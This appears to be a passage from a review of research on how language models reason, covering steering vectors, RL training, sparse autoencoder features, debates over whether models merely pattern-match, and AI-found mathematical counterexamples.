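A few vectors, used intermittently, could in principle carry enough information to dictate correct answers, although Venhoff and colleagues argue that they cannot. A choice among 15 categories can carry almost 4 bits, so 50 choices could carry nearly 200, while a three-digit answer needs about 10. But it is hard to see how a general push towards calculating could encode a particular number, so the base model probably does much of the computation in each step. The reasoning model more likely contributes the timing of the steps. Deciding when to check a result may require detecting that something is wrong with it, and in the hybrid the reasoning model can do that.

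Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They kept a model's weights fixed and used RL to train a single vector, which they added at one layer for every token, so the method didn't rely on a reasoning model to determine when to apply it. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, vectors at many layers recovered much of the improvement from RL on all the weights. Such a small change is unlikely to add many new reasoning mechanisms, so the result supports the idea that RL draws on existing ones.

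It also suggests that part of what RL adds may simply be a good way to start an answer. In the Qwen model, a vector at the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the base model and the fully trained one, and it mainly made the model more likely to start its answer with "To". Starting the base model's answer with "To", without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's effect. In the Llama model, the corresponding word was "Step", and the effect was weaker.

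The low recovery for distilled models is harder to interpret. The base models might lack the mechanisms, or, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, the vectors might be too crude to trigger them. The 14B distilled model shows signs of the second problem. On MATH-500, two of its categories, restating the problem and commenting on its own progress, accounted for 99% of the steered positions, so the hybrid was rarely steered toward any other kind of step. All the test problems were mathematical, and many of the categories concern calculation, so the results may not apply to other kinds of reasoning, such as legal or scientific reasoning.

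### Expressed doubt and backtracking

An earlier study by Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, compared five models distilled from R1 with five ordinary models on 100 varied tasks. The distilled models wrote about twice as many sentences, and more of their sentences expressed uncertainty, tested an idea on an example or backtracked.

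The researchers made a steering vector for each behaviour from average activations and tested the vectors on 50 new tasks in three distilled models. Adding the uncertainty vector made the models express more doubt, and subtracting it made them express less. The vectors for backtracking and testing examples worked the same way. The experiment measured only what the models wrote, not how confident they were or how well they recognised their mistakes.

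Backtracking may begin with something already present in the base model. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), Ward, Lin and colleagues fed chains of thought by R1-Distill-Llama-8B to its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the base model's activations at layer 10, about 8 to 13 tokens before each instance of backtracking, and subtracted the average over the chains as a whole. The difference is a direction derived entirely from the base model's activations.

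When Ward and colleagues added this direction, derived from the base model, to the distilled model, it wrote "wait" and "hmm" much more often. A direction derived from the distilled model worked about equally well, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something that distillation later connects to backtracking. The direction does not directly raise the score of "wait" in the output, so it isn't just a signal to write that word.

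The direction is only part of the mechanism, since it is active in much of the text and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Adding random noise also increased the number of "wait" tokens, though much less. Ward and colleagues studied only one pair of models, and the later hybrid recovered nothing for that pair. The two results are compatible, because the base model could contain a signal that helps trigger backtracking but be unable to use it.

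### Features that appear only after fine-tuning

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, studied the same pair of models and seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 directions, or features, on layer 19 of the distilled model. They looked for features especially active around ten words typical of R1's chains of thought, and picked out by hand 46 that seemed to correspond to uncertainty, exploring alternatives or reflecting on earlier steps.

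Strengthening one of these features raised the score on AIME 2024 from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more problems out of 30. It also raised the MATH-500 score by 1.8 points and the GPQA-Diamond score by 3 points. However, the researchers had already selected the best of the 46 features by their effect on MATH-500. Another feature made the chains up to 20.5% longer.

To find out when the features arise, the researchers started with an autoencoder trained on the base model and ordinary text, then continued its training on other combinations of model and text. They counted a feature as present if the new autoencoder had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own direction.

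| Model | Text | Share of the 46 features present |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Ordinary | 0% |
| Distilled | Ordinary | 0% |
| Base | Chains of thought | 4% |
| Distilled | Chains of thought | 51–60% |

The last row gives a range because the researchers reached that combination by two routes. The last two rows are the most informative to compare. Both models read chains of thought, but the features mostly appear only in the distilled one, which is evidence that fine-tuning changed something at layer 19. However, the method is not very sensitive. It missed at least 40% of the features even in the model they came from, and it would count a feature as absent if training had merely rotated it. Ward and colleagues' two backtracking directions, which have a similarity of 0.74, would only just have counted as the same.

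The two studies' findings therefore conflict less than their conclusions. Ward and colleagues found a useful direction in the base model at layer 10, while Galichin and colleagues found that certain other directions are mostly missing from it at layer 19. Both could be true if distillation builds new features in later layers that respond to signals already present in earlier layers. To test this, researchers could strengthen the layer 10 direction in the distilled model and see whether the layer 19 features become active. Neither study's main results concern a model trained with RL alone, so they don't contradict the claim that RL mostly teaches timing.

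It is also doubtful that features like these represent reasoning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected features that were much more active in reasoning text than in other text, across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Between 45% and 90% of these features became active when the researchers inserted a few associated words into text that contained no reasoning. For the remaining features they analysed, a language model wrote non-reasoning text that activated the feature, or paraphrased a real chain of thought so that the text no longer activated it. None of the features they analysed passed all the tests.

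Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this. A common type of sparse autoencoder is trained with a penalty for every feature it uses, so it captures a simple cue that recurs in all reasoning text more readily than content that varies. Suppose each activation contains a cue of size 1, such as a signal for "wait", plus content of the same total size spread over 100 directions. If the penalty shrinks every coordinate by 0.2, the cue keeps 0.8 of its size, but most of the content's coordinates drop to zero because they are typically only about 0.1 each. Ma and colleagues' theorem implies that the autoencoder keeps at most about 5% of the content's squared length. Galichin and colleagues are especially open to this criticism because they chose features by their activity around particular words. Steering with such a feature can still improve results, since writing "wait" at the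 right moment may lead the model to check its work.

### Learning to reason from right answers

It isn't obvious why RL produces step-by-step reasoning, because the reward typically depends on the final answer and gives no direct information about which steps were good. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* proves what happens in a simple case.

The input lists the links of two separate chains of $n$ points each, in shuffled order, and gives a starting point. The model has to name the last point on the same chain. It writes one point at a time until it reaches the end of either chain, and it gets a reward of 1 if that is the right end. It can move forward along a link, move backward, or jump elsewhere. Moving forward at every step is the efficient solution, but a model that wanders back and forth along the right chain will also get the reward eventually.

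The theorems concern a one-layer transformer with simplified attention and a slight initial preference for moving forward. If a share $c$ of the training examples start within a fixed number of steps of the end, then after a training time of at most order $n^2/(c\,\varepsilon^2)$, the model moves forward with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ at every step. It does so from any starting point, even one further from the end than any in training. But if every example needs at least a fixed fraction of $n$ steps, the model barely changes until the training time is exponential in $n$.

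A simplified calculation shows why easy examples matter. Suppose the model moves forward with probability 0.9 at each step and otherwise jumps at random, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. It succeeds on 86% of three-step problems but barely more than 50% of 100-step problems, where it almost always jumps at some point. If training raises the probability of a forward step to 0.91, success on three-step problems rises by 1.2 percentage points, which is enough to show up in the reward. Success on 100-step problems rises by only about 0.003 points, so the reward provides almost no information about which way to improve.

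The proof makes some strong assumptions, for example that training adjusts only the attention weights and that every example is either easy or very hard. The main results also held in separate experiments without most of these simplifications. But the theory does require the model to have some initial ability, because RL has to start from attempts that are occasionally right for the right reason. This fits the evidence that RL strengthens what a base model can already do.

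A test on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gave similar results. The problems were systems of equations in which some variables depended on others, with difficulty levels from 1 to 15. After RL on level 15 alone, the model solved 52.9% of new level 15 problems. It solved 96.2% of them after RL on a mixture of all the levels, and 91.6% after a mixture of levels 1 to 10. Training on only very easy problems did not work either. The researchers also trained the model on problems with a single chain of dependent variables. In 98 of the 100 correct solutions they examined, it traced the chain back from the variable in the question and then calculated the values in order.

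### Learning curves

A model can also learn to reason from examples that write out each step. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on invented facts about 1,000 entities. Some models learned to write the intermediate steps before the answer, and others learned to answer directly. All the models saw every individual fact, but the multi-step training problems used only 90% of the entities. The test problems used the other 10%.

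| Task | Accuracy with written steps | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| Find the largest or smallest of three values | 96% | 91% |
| Sort three entities by value | 92% | 18% |
| Combine two facts | 100% | 0% |
| Find the one entity that meets three conditions | 7% | 0% |

Written steps helped most when facts had to build on one another, as in the two-step questions that models struggle to answer in a single pass. Writing out steps is useful only if the model can do each of them, so it did not help much with the last task, where the model usually listed the right candidates for each condition but couldn't identify the one that appeared in every list.

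For the first two tasks, accuracy over the course of training followed an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{accuracy}(t) = \frac{L}{1+e^{-k(\log_{10} t - \log_{10} t_0)}}$$

Here $t$ is the number of training steps, $L$ is the final level, $t_0$ is the step at which accuracy reaches half of $L$, and $k$ is the steepness. For sorting three entities with the most training data, the fitted values were $L = 0.906$, $t_0 = 55{,}000$ and $k = 6.45$. Accuracy is therefore 45% at 55,000 steps and about 79% at 110,000. For sorting five entities, the halfway point was 118,000 steps, and with less data it was 200,000. Training stopped at 200,000 steps, so the final level for that last curve is extrapolated.

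Pengmei and colleagues compare written steps to a catalyst, which speeds up a chemical reaction by replacing one large barrier with several smaller ones. The curve describes the timing well but doesn't show what changes in the network, unlike studies that track hidden features before performance improves.

Partway through training, the models often gave a right answer after wrong steps. The gap between answer accuracy and step accuracy later closed, and the researchers interpret this as the models finding answers by a shortcut before learning to follow the written procedure. Guessing and scoring could explain some of the gap more simply. A model that picks one of three entities at random is right a third of the time, whatever steps it wrote. For sorting, the researchers gave partial credit for the answer, but gave credit for the full sequence of steps and answer only if all of it was correct,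 which creates a gap even without a shortcut.

### Before and during the answer

If post-training mainly improves how a model works through a problem, it should change the model's activations more after the model has started writing than when it has just read the question. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning as State Transition* on seven versions of Qwen2.5-7B from different stages of training. They trained probes on logic puzzles, mathematics problems and a set of factual questions to predict the correct answer from the last layer's activation.

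Post-training made little difference to the accuracy of probes applied before the model wrote anything. On the hardest true-or-false version of one puzzle, the best post-trained model improved on the base model by 2 percentage points in probe accuracy and 30 points in the accuracy of its written answers. Across all the tasks, the largest gain in probe accuracy was less than a quarter of the largest gain in written accuracy.

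That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. On the easier levels of another logic task, the probe was already 100% accurate for the base model and could not improve. On two-option mathematics questions, written accuracy rose by 54 points, so the base model must have started at 46% or lower, below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the improvement must therefore come from learning to give a usable answer at all.

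As the models wrote their chains of thought, probe accuracy rose on the harder reasoning tasks and reached a higher level in the strongest reasoning models. It stayed roughly constant on the factual questions. Accuracy fell on the logic task where it was nearly perfect from the start, most of all in strong reasoning models, so a long chain can also lead a model away from an answer it had.

Zhang and colleagues then gave one model chains of thought written by others. The probe's accuracy depended mostly on which model had written the chain and much less on which model was reading it. Even the base model's activations became more informative when it read a chain by DeepSeek-R1. Rows of dots, repetitions of the question and chains about unrelated problems did not help, so the improvement came from the content of the text. This fits the view that post-training mostly changes what a model writes,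 and that the base model could already use good reasoning when given it. But late in a chain, the probe may just be detecting an answer that the text already states.

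## Whether internal structure separates reasoning from pattern matching

Skeptics of reasoning in language models often say that the models only match patterns in their training data. That claim can mean at least three things, and an experiment may refute one of them while supporting another.

### Three meanings of pattern matching

A model might recall a stored answer, as most adults do with 7 × 8. It might combine local heuristics, as some language models seem to do in arithmetic. Or it might follow a real procedure that works only on problems close to its training examples, such as a way of adding that fails on numbers longer than ten digits. Each should leave different traces inside the network.

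| Meaning | Internal evidence for it | Internal evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a stored answer | No intermediate result affects the answer | Swapping an intermediate result changes the answer as predicted, on questions absent from training |
| Combining local heuristics | Removing a component mainly harms the questions that its rule fits | The same components handle every question in the range, including those where simple rules conflict |
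| Following a procedure that works only near the training data | The steps depend on details of the training examples, such as particular positions in the text | The same components carry out the same steps on longer or unfamiliar inputs |

Patching experiments on familiar problems can't detect the limits of a procedure, such as the path-finding network's method, which could climb only five levels.

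A single answer can also involve all three. Someone who multiplies 37 × 46 on paper recalls the single-digit products, follows a procedure to combine them, and may use a rough estimate to catch mistakes. Only pure recall of the final answer rules out deliberate reasoning as defined here.

### Matching pieces of computations

An influential version of the sceptical argument comes from Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*. They represented each problem as a graph of intermediate results. For 7 × 49, the graph includes 7 × 9 = 63, the carried 6, 7 × 4 = 28 and 28 + 6 = 34, which lead to 343. They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without choosing neighbours. Their argument has four premises:

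1. Models fail on problems larger than those in training. After training on about 1.8 million multiplication questions, GPT-3 was nearly perfect on new questions of the same sizes but failed on larger ones. Training it on written steps did not solve this.
2. Models succeed when they have seen the pieces before. The partial computations behind right answers appeared in the training data much more often than those behind wrong answers.
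3. Surface patterns explain some partial successes. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can get it right without doing the rest of the calculation.
4. Errors build up over long computations.

The second premise most directly concerns pattern matching, and its evidence is a correlation. A model that looks up stored pieces would do better on common ones, but so would a model that has learned a general step and carries it out more reliably on familiar numbers. Dziri and colleagues could not distinguish these two possibilities because they had no access to the models' activations.

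Their fourth premise rests on a proof. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, and a model that has gone wrong returns to the right result with probability at most $c$ per step. If $s_n$ is the chance of being right after $n$ steps, then

$$s_n \leq (1-\varepsilon-c)\,s_{n-1} + c$$

and this bound approaches $c/(c+\varepsilon)$ as the number of steps grows. With a 1% error rate and no recovery, accuracy after 100 steps is about 37%. If the model repairs a wrong result 9% of the time at each step, the bound levels off at 90%, however long the problem is. Dziri and colleagues assume that recovery is very rare because it happens only by luck, but a model that checks its work could recover more often. The proof also applies to a person with a pencil who makes occasional slips, so it concerns reliability more than pattern matching.

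### Changed numbers and irrelevant details

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal rather than repeating steps seen before. They turned 100 of the GSM8K school math problems into templates and made 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. They argue that someone who understands a solution should be able to apply it to new numbers and ignore irrelevant details. Models often can't, so they are probably imitating solutions from their training data.

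The evidence that changing the numbers in a question hurts performance is weak. Most models did slightly worse on the new versions than on the originals, but Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that these drops are not statistically significant under the test that some critics prefer. Scores also varied between sets of 100 questions, which they take as a sign of fragile reasoning. But Gemma 2 9B, for example, averaged 79% with a standard deviation of 3.0 points, which is less than the 4.1 or so that independent random errors would produce at that accuracy.

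Irrelevant details had a much larger effect. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. These are average scores for three models of the time:

| Model | New names and numbers | Two extra relevant clauses | An irrelevant clause |
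|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Extra steps did not lower the score of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, but irrelevant clauses lowered it by 15 points. Giving models eight solved versions of the same question, without the irrelevant clause, helped some considerably and others hardly at all.

Subtracting the small kiwis looks like a local heuristic in which words such as "smaller" trigger subtraction. It could also come from the reasonable assumption that a school problem includes only relevant details. The wrong answers alone don't show which explanation is correct, or whether the rest of the solution was sound.

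### What an irrelevant clause changes inside a model

In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) looked for the cause of these mistakes inside the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B. They began with problems the model solved correctly and examined its activations just before the final answer. By layer 22, probes could no longer identify names and objects from the story. The numbers needed for the calculation became readable at layer 40, and the answer became readable between layer 40 and the last layer.

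Between these changes, the model appears to plan which operations to perform. To test this, Qu and Gomes used pairs of problems that differed by one operation. They gave the model the harder problem and a written solution that left out the extra step. Then they replaced the activation at the solution's last token with one from the easier problem, for which the same solution was complete. If that activation contained the easier problem's plan, the model should stop and give its answer. The swap had an effect of 0.08 at layer 30 and 0.88 at layer 36, where 1 is the full effect.

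They traced the mistakes caused by irrelevant clauses to this planning stage, and to a small set of attention heads that read from those clauses. Some of these heads pushed the model towards the wrong plan. Others pushed against it, and strengthening them corrected 51% of the failures.

Llama therefore seems to solve these problems in an orderly series of steps, but misleading input can easily cause an error in one of them. This makes fragile answers weaker evidence that a model lacks a procedure. However, the heads that choose the operations might rely on a heuristic such as "smaller means subtract", so the sceptics could still be right about that step.

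### Puzzles that grow longer

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the most publicised sceptical paper, tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable size. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $N$ disks this takes at least $2^N - 1$ moves, so 5 disks take 31 and 8 take 255. The argument is that a model with a general method should keep applying it as the puzzle grows. Instead, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size, even when the prompt contained the algorithm. Near that size, the models also started writing shorter chains of thought, although they were well below the length limit.

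Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the tests measured the wrong things. Models sometimes stopped listing moves and explained that the answer would be too long. Some versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk tower, they usually wrote a correct one, though there were too few trials to give a precise success rate.

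The revised version of Shojaee and colleagues' paper removes the impossible puzzles and answers the objection about output length. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40, long before the model could run out of space. By Lawsen's own corrected estimate, a full list of moves would fit for up to 12 or 13 disks. Writing a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi is also weak evidence of reasoning, because the puzzle is a standard programming exercise and a model could recall the solution.

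Random errors don't fully explain the failures either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. If it succeeded 97% of the time and every move carried the same risk of error, it should have solved eight disks about 78% of the time. But for eight or more disks, almost none of the solutions in its chains of thought were right, so something besides the number of moves made the puzzle harder.

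Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, which removed the problem of long outputs, but the model still struggled at around eight disks. The River Crossing results were very different once they used only solvable versions. In this puzzle, pairs made up of a person and their agent must cross a river in a small boat, and nobody may be with another person's agent unless their own agent is there too. Gemini reliably solved it for 100 pairs with a boat that holds four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three.

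In the larger puzzle, one pair can stay with the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time. This takes 197 crossings but repeats the same two moves. Gemini could therefore sustain a short routine for a long time, but had more difficulty when few sequences of moves were valid. The puzzle results best fit the third meaning of pattern matching, since these models had working procedures that failed outside a certain range. The models tested were from 2025, and the range may have changed a good deal since.

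### Predicting which procedures will generalise

The opposing argument is that how a model acquired a procedure doesn't matter. Children learn long division by copying worked examples, but they are still reasoning when they apply it to new numbers. On this view, a model reasons if it produces intermediate results, uses them to reach its answer, and can do the same on new problems. Several networks meet the first two conditions, as patching experiments have shown, but the third is harder to meet.

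Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed a way to predict when small transformers will handle inputs longer than those in training. They designed a programming language, RASP-L, whose operations correspond to what a transformer layer can easily do. It has no loops and allows almost no arithmetic on positions in the text. They conjecture that a transformer will usually handle longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length, and if the training data is varied enough to rule out even shorter programs that work only on the training examples.

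Copying shows the idea. To copy "a c d b", a network that has just written "c" can find the earlier "c" and write whatever followed it. This works for a list of any length if all the symbols are different. With "a a b a", the network can't tell which earlier "a" to look for, so it has to keep track of exact positions. The results on longer inputs matched the conjecture:

| Task | Short program known | Result on longer inputs |
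|---|---|---|
| Counting from one number to another | Yes | Nearly perfect at length 100 after training up to 50 |
| Copying symbols that are all different | Yes | Perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
| Sorting | Yes | Strong at length 50 after training up to 35 |
| Copying repeated symbols | No | Failed |
| Addition and parity | No | No better than chance with five or more extra symbols |

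"No" means only that the researchers knew of no short program, so their judgement could have been influenced by which tasks networks already failed. They ran a better test by rewriting the hard tasks so that short programs existed. For addition, they labelled matching digits with letters and had the network write the last digit first, so that 54 + 37 = 91 became "a5 b4 + a3 b7 > b1 a9". After training on numbers of up to 40 or more digits, most networks could add 50-digit numbers perfectly, even with the longest possible carries. Networks given the labels but the usual digit order failed on long carries until the training data contained more of them. For parity, every network trained on lengths up to 40 succeeded at length 50 when it wrote a running tally.

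Writing out intermediate steps made the networks less accurate at finding the most common symbol in a list when those steps looked natural to people but had no short RASP-L program.

These results undercut the general conclusion in *Faith and Fate*. Zhou and colleagues point out that *Faith and Fate* measured a task's complexity by the steps an ordinary computer would take, which may differ greatly from the steps a transformer needs. Sorting, for example, is complicated on a computer but takes one line of RASP-L. The same kind of network, trained in the same way, learned a procedure that extended to longer problems in one format but not in another. Using a transformer therefore doesn't make a limited procedure unavoidable, at least for tasks like these.

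The extensions were modest, though, and the conjecture predicts how a network will behave without establishing how it works inside. The researchers also tested the counting networks on random sequences that broke the usual order. The networks almost always wrote the previous number plus one, as the proposed program would, but sometimes stopped too early, which probably explains many of their failures on longer sequences.

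### New mathematics and easy questions

By late 2026, AI systems had solved several famous open problems in mathematics. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which says that a map built from polynomials has an inverse of the same kind if the determinant of its table of slopes is a constant other than zero. A counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that this is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), noted that it is very quick to check and that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find it. In December, a five-page paper by Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, about linear maps on infinite-dimensional spaces, again with a counterexample. Proof-checking programs accepted a formal version, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026) reports in *Has an artificial intelligence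 solved the invariant subspace problem?*

A model can't recall the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, so these results rule out the first meaning of pattern matching for the solutions as a whole. The models may still have recalled many of the facts and techniques they used, as mathematicians do. The results also rule out the strongest form of the third meaning, in which models can only solve close variants of problems in their training data.

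They are weaker evidence about heuristics, because a system that can check its attempts does not need each one to succeed. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 500 attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one success. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came from about 10,000 agents working for 88 hours. In such a search, heuristics could suggest steps and a proof checker could reject the bad ones. The whole system would then be reasoning by the definition used here, even if no single forward pass followed a dependable procedure.

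Reliability on easy questions is a separate matter. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, derived from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on every repeated attempt and close variant.

This is a better-controlled form of the inconsistency that Mirzadeh and colleagues were looking for, but it doesn't necessarily come from pattern matching. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on each attempt would get five in a row right only 86% of the time. To show that a model depends on particular wordings, researchers would need to find that it keeps failing on the same variants. 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text, so many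 of the failures may have happened before any reasoning began.

### From small networks to large ones

The clearest internal evidence for general procedures comes from small networks trained on one task. This shows that training can produce such procedures in a transformer, but a language model learns many tasks at once and may have several ways of producing the same answer. In the hidden Markov experiments, for instance, language models contained better estimates of the hidden state than their predictions reflected. So finding a small network's mechanism inside a large model does not show that the large model relies on it.

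The sceptical argument also goes beyond its evidence. GPT-3's failure to multiply longer numbers after fine-tuning is evidence about GPT-3 and that training method, but it can't establish a limit for all later models.

Experiments on large models avoid this problem. Suppressing the J-space in Claude, for example, almost eliminated two-step inferences. Qu and Gomes also repeated their work on two smaller models from other developers and found a similar series of stages in Llama when it answered questions that required combining several facts. But these experiments mostly used short problems that the models could usually solve. None of the studies of internal structure described here examined the models that produced the new proofs.

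### Explanations that fit the wrong mechanism

An explanation can match a network's activations well and still describe the wrong procedure. In one of the modular addition networks, the clock formula fitted the output well enough that it might have convinced researchers who hadn't thought of the pizza method, which fitted almost perfectly. Researchers who test only one algorithm can't tell how well others would fit. The more freedom they have in matching an algorithm's steps to parts of a network, the easier it is to find a match, as with probes that are too powerful.

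The four stages in Llama carry some of this risk. Qu and Gomes based them partly on theories of how people solve word problems. When their probe could no longer identify names and objects, the information was no longer linearly readable at one position, but the model could have kept it elsewhere. Ablating the planning heads made accuracy collapse on problems the model normally solves, but this could also happen if the heads carried information that every stage needs. Strengthening some of the heads corrected mistakes, which is better evidence because general damage to the network would be unlikely to improve its answers.

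A stricter test would require the explanation to predict specific wrong answers as well as right ones. If the planning stage works as described, giving the model the plan from a version of the kiwi problem that lacks the irrelevant clause should change its answer from 185 to 190. A plan that adds the five small kiwis should change it to 195. An explanation that merely fits the activations would be unlikely to predict both answers, especially across many new problems.
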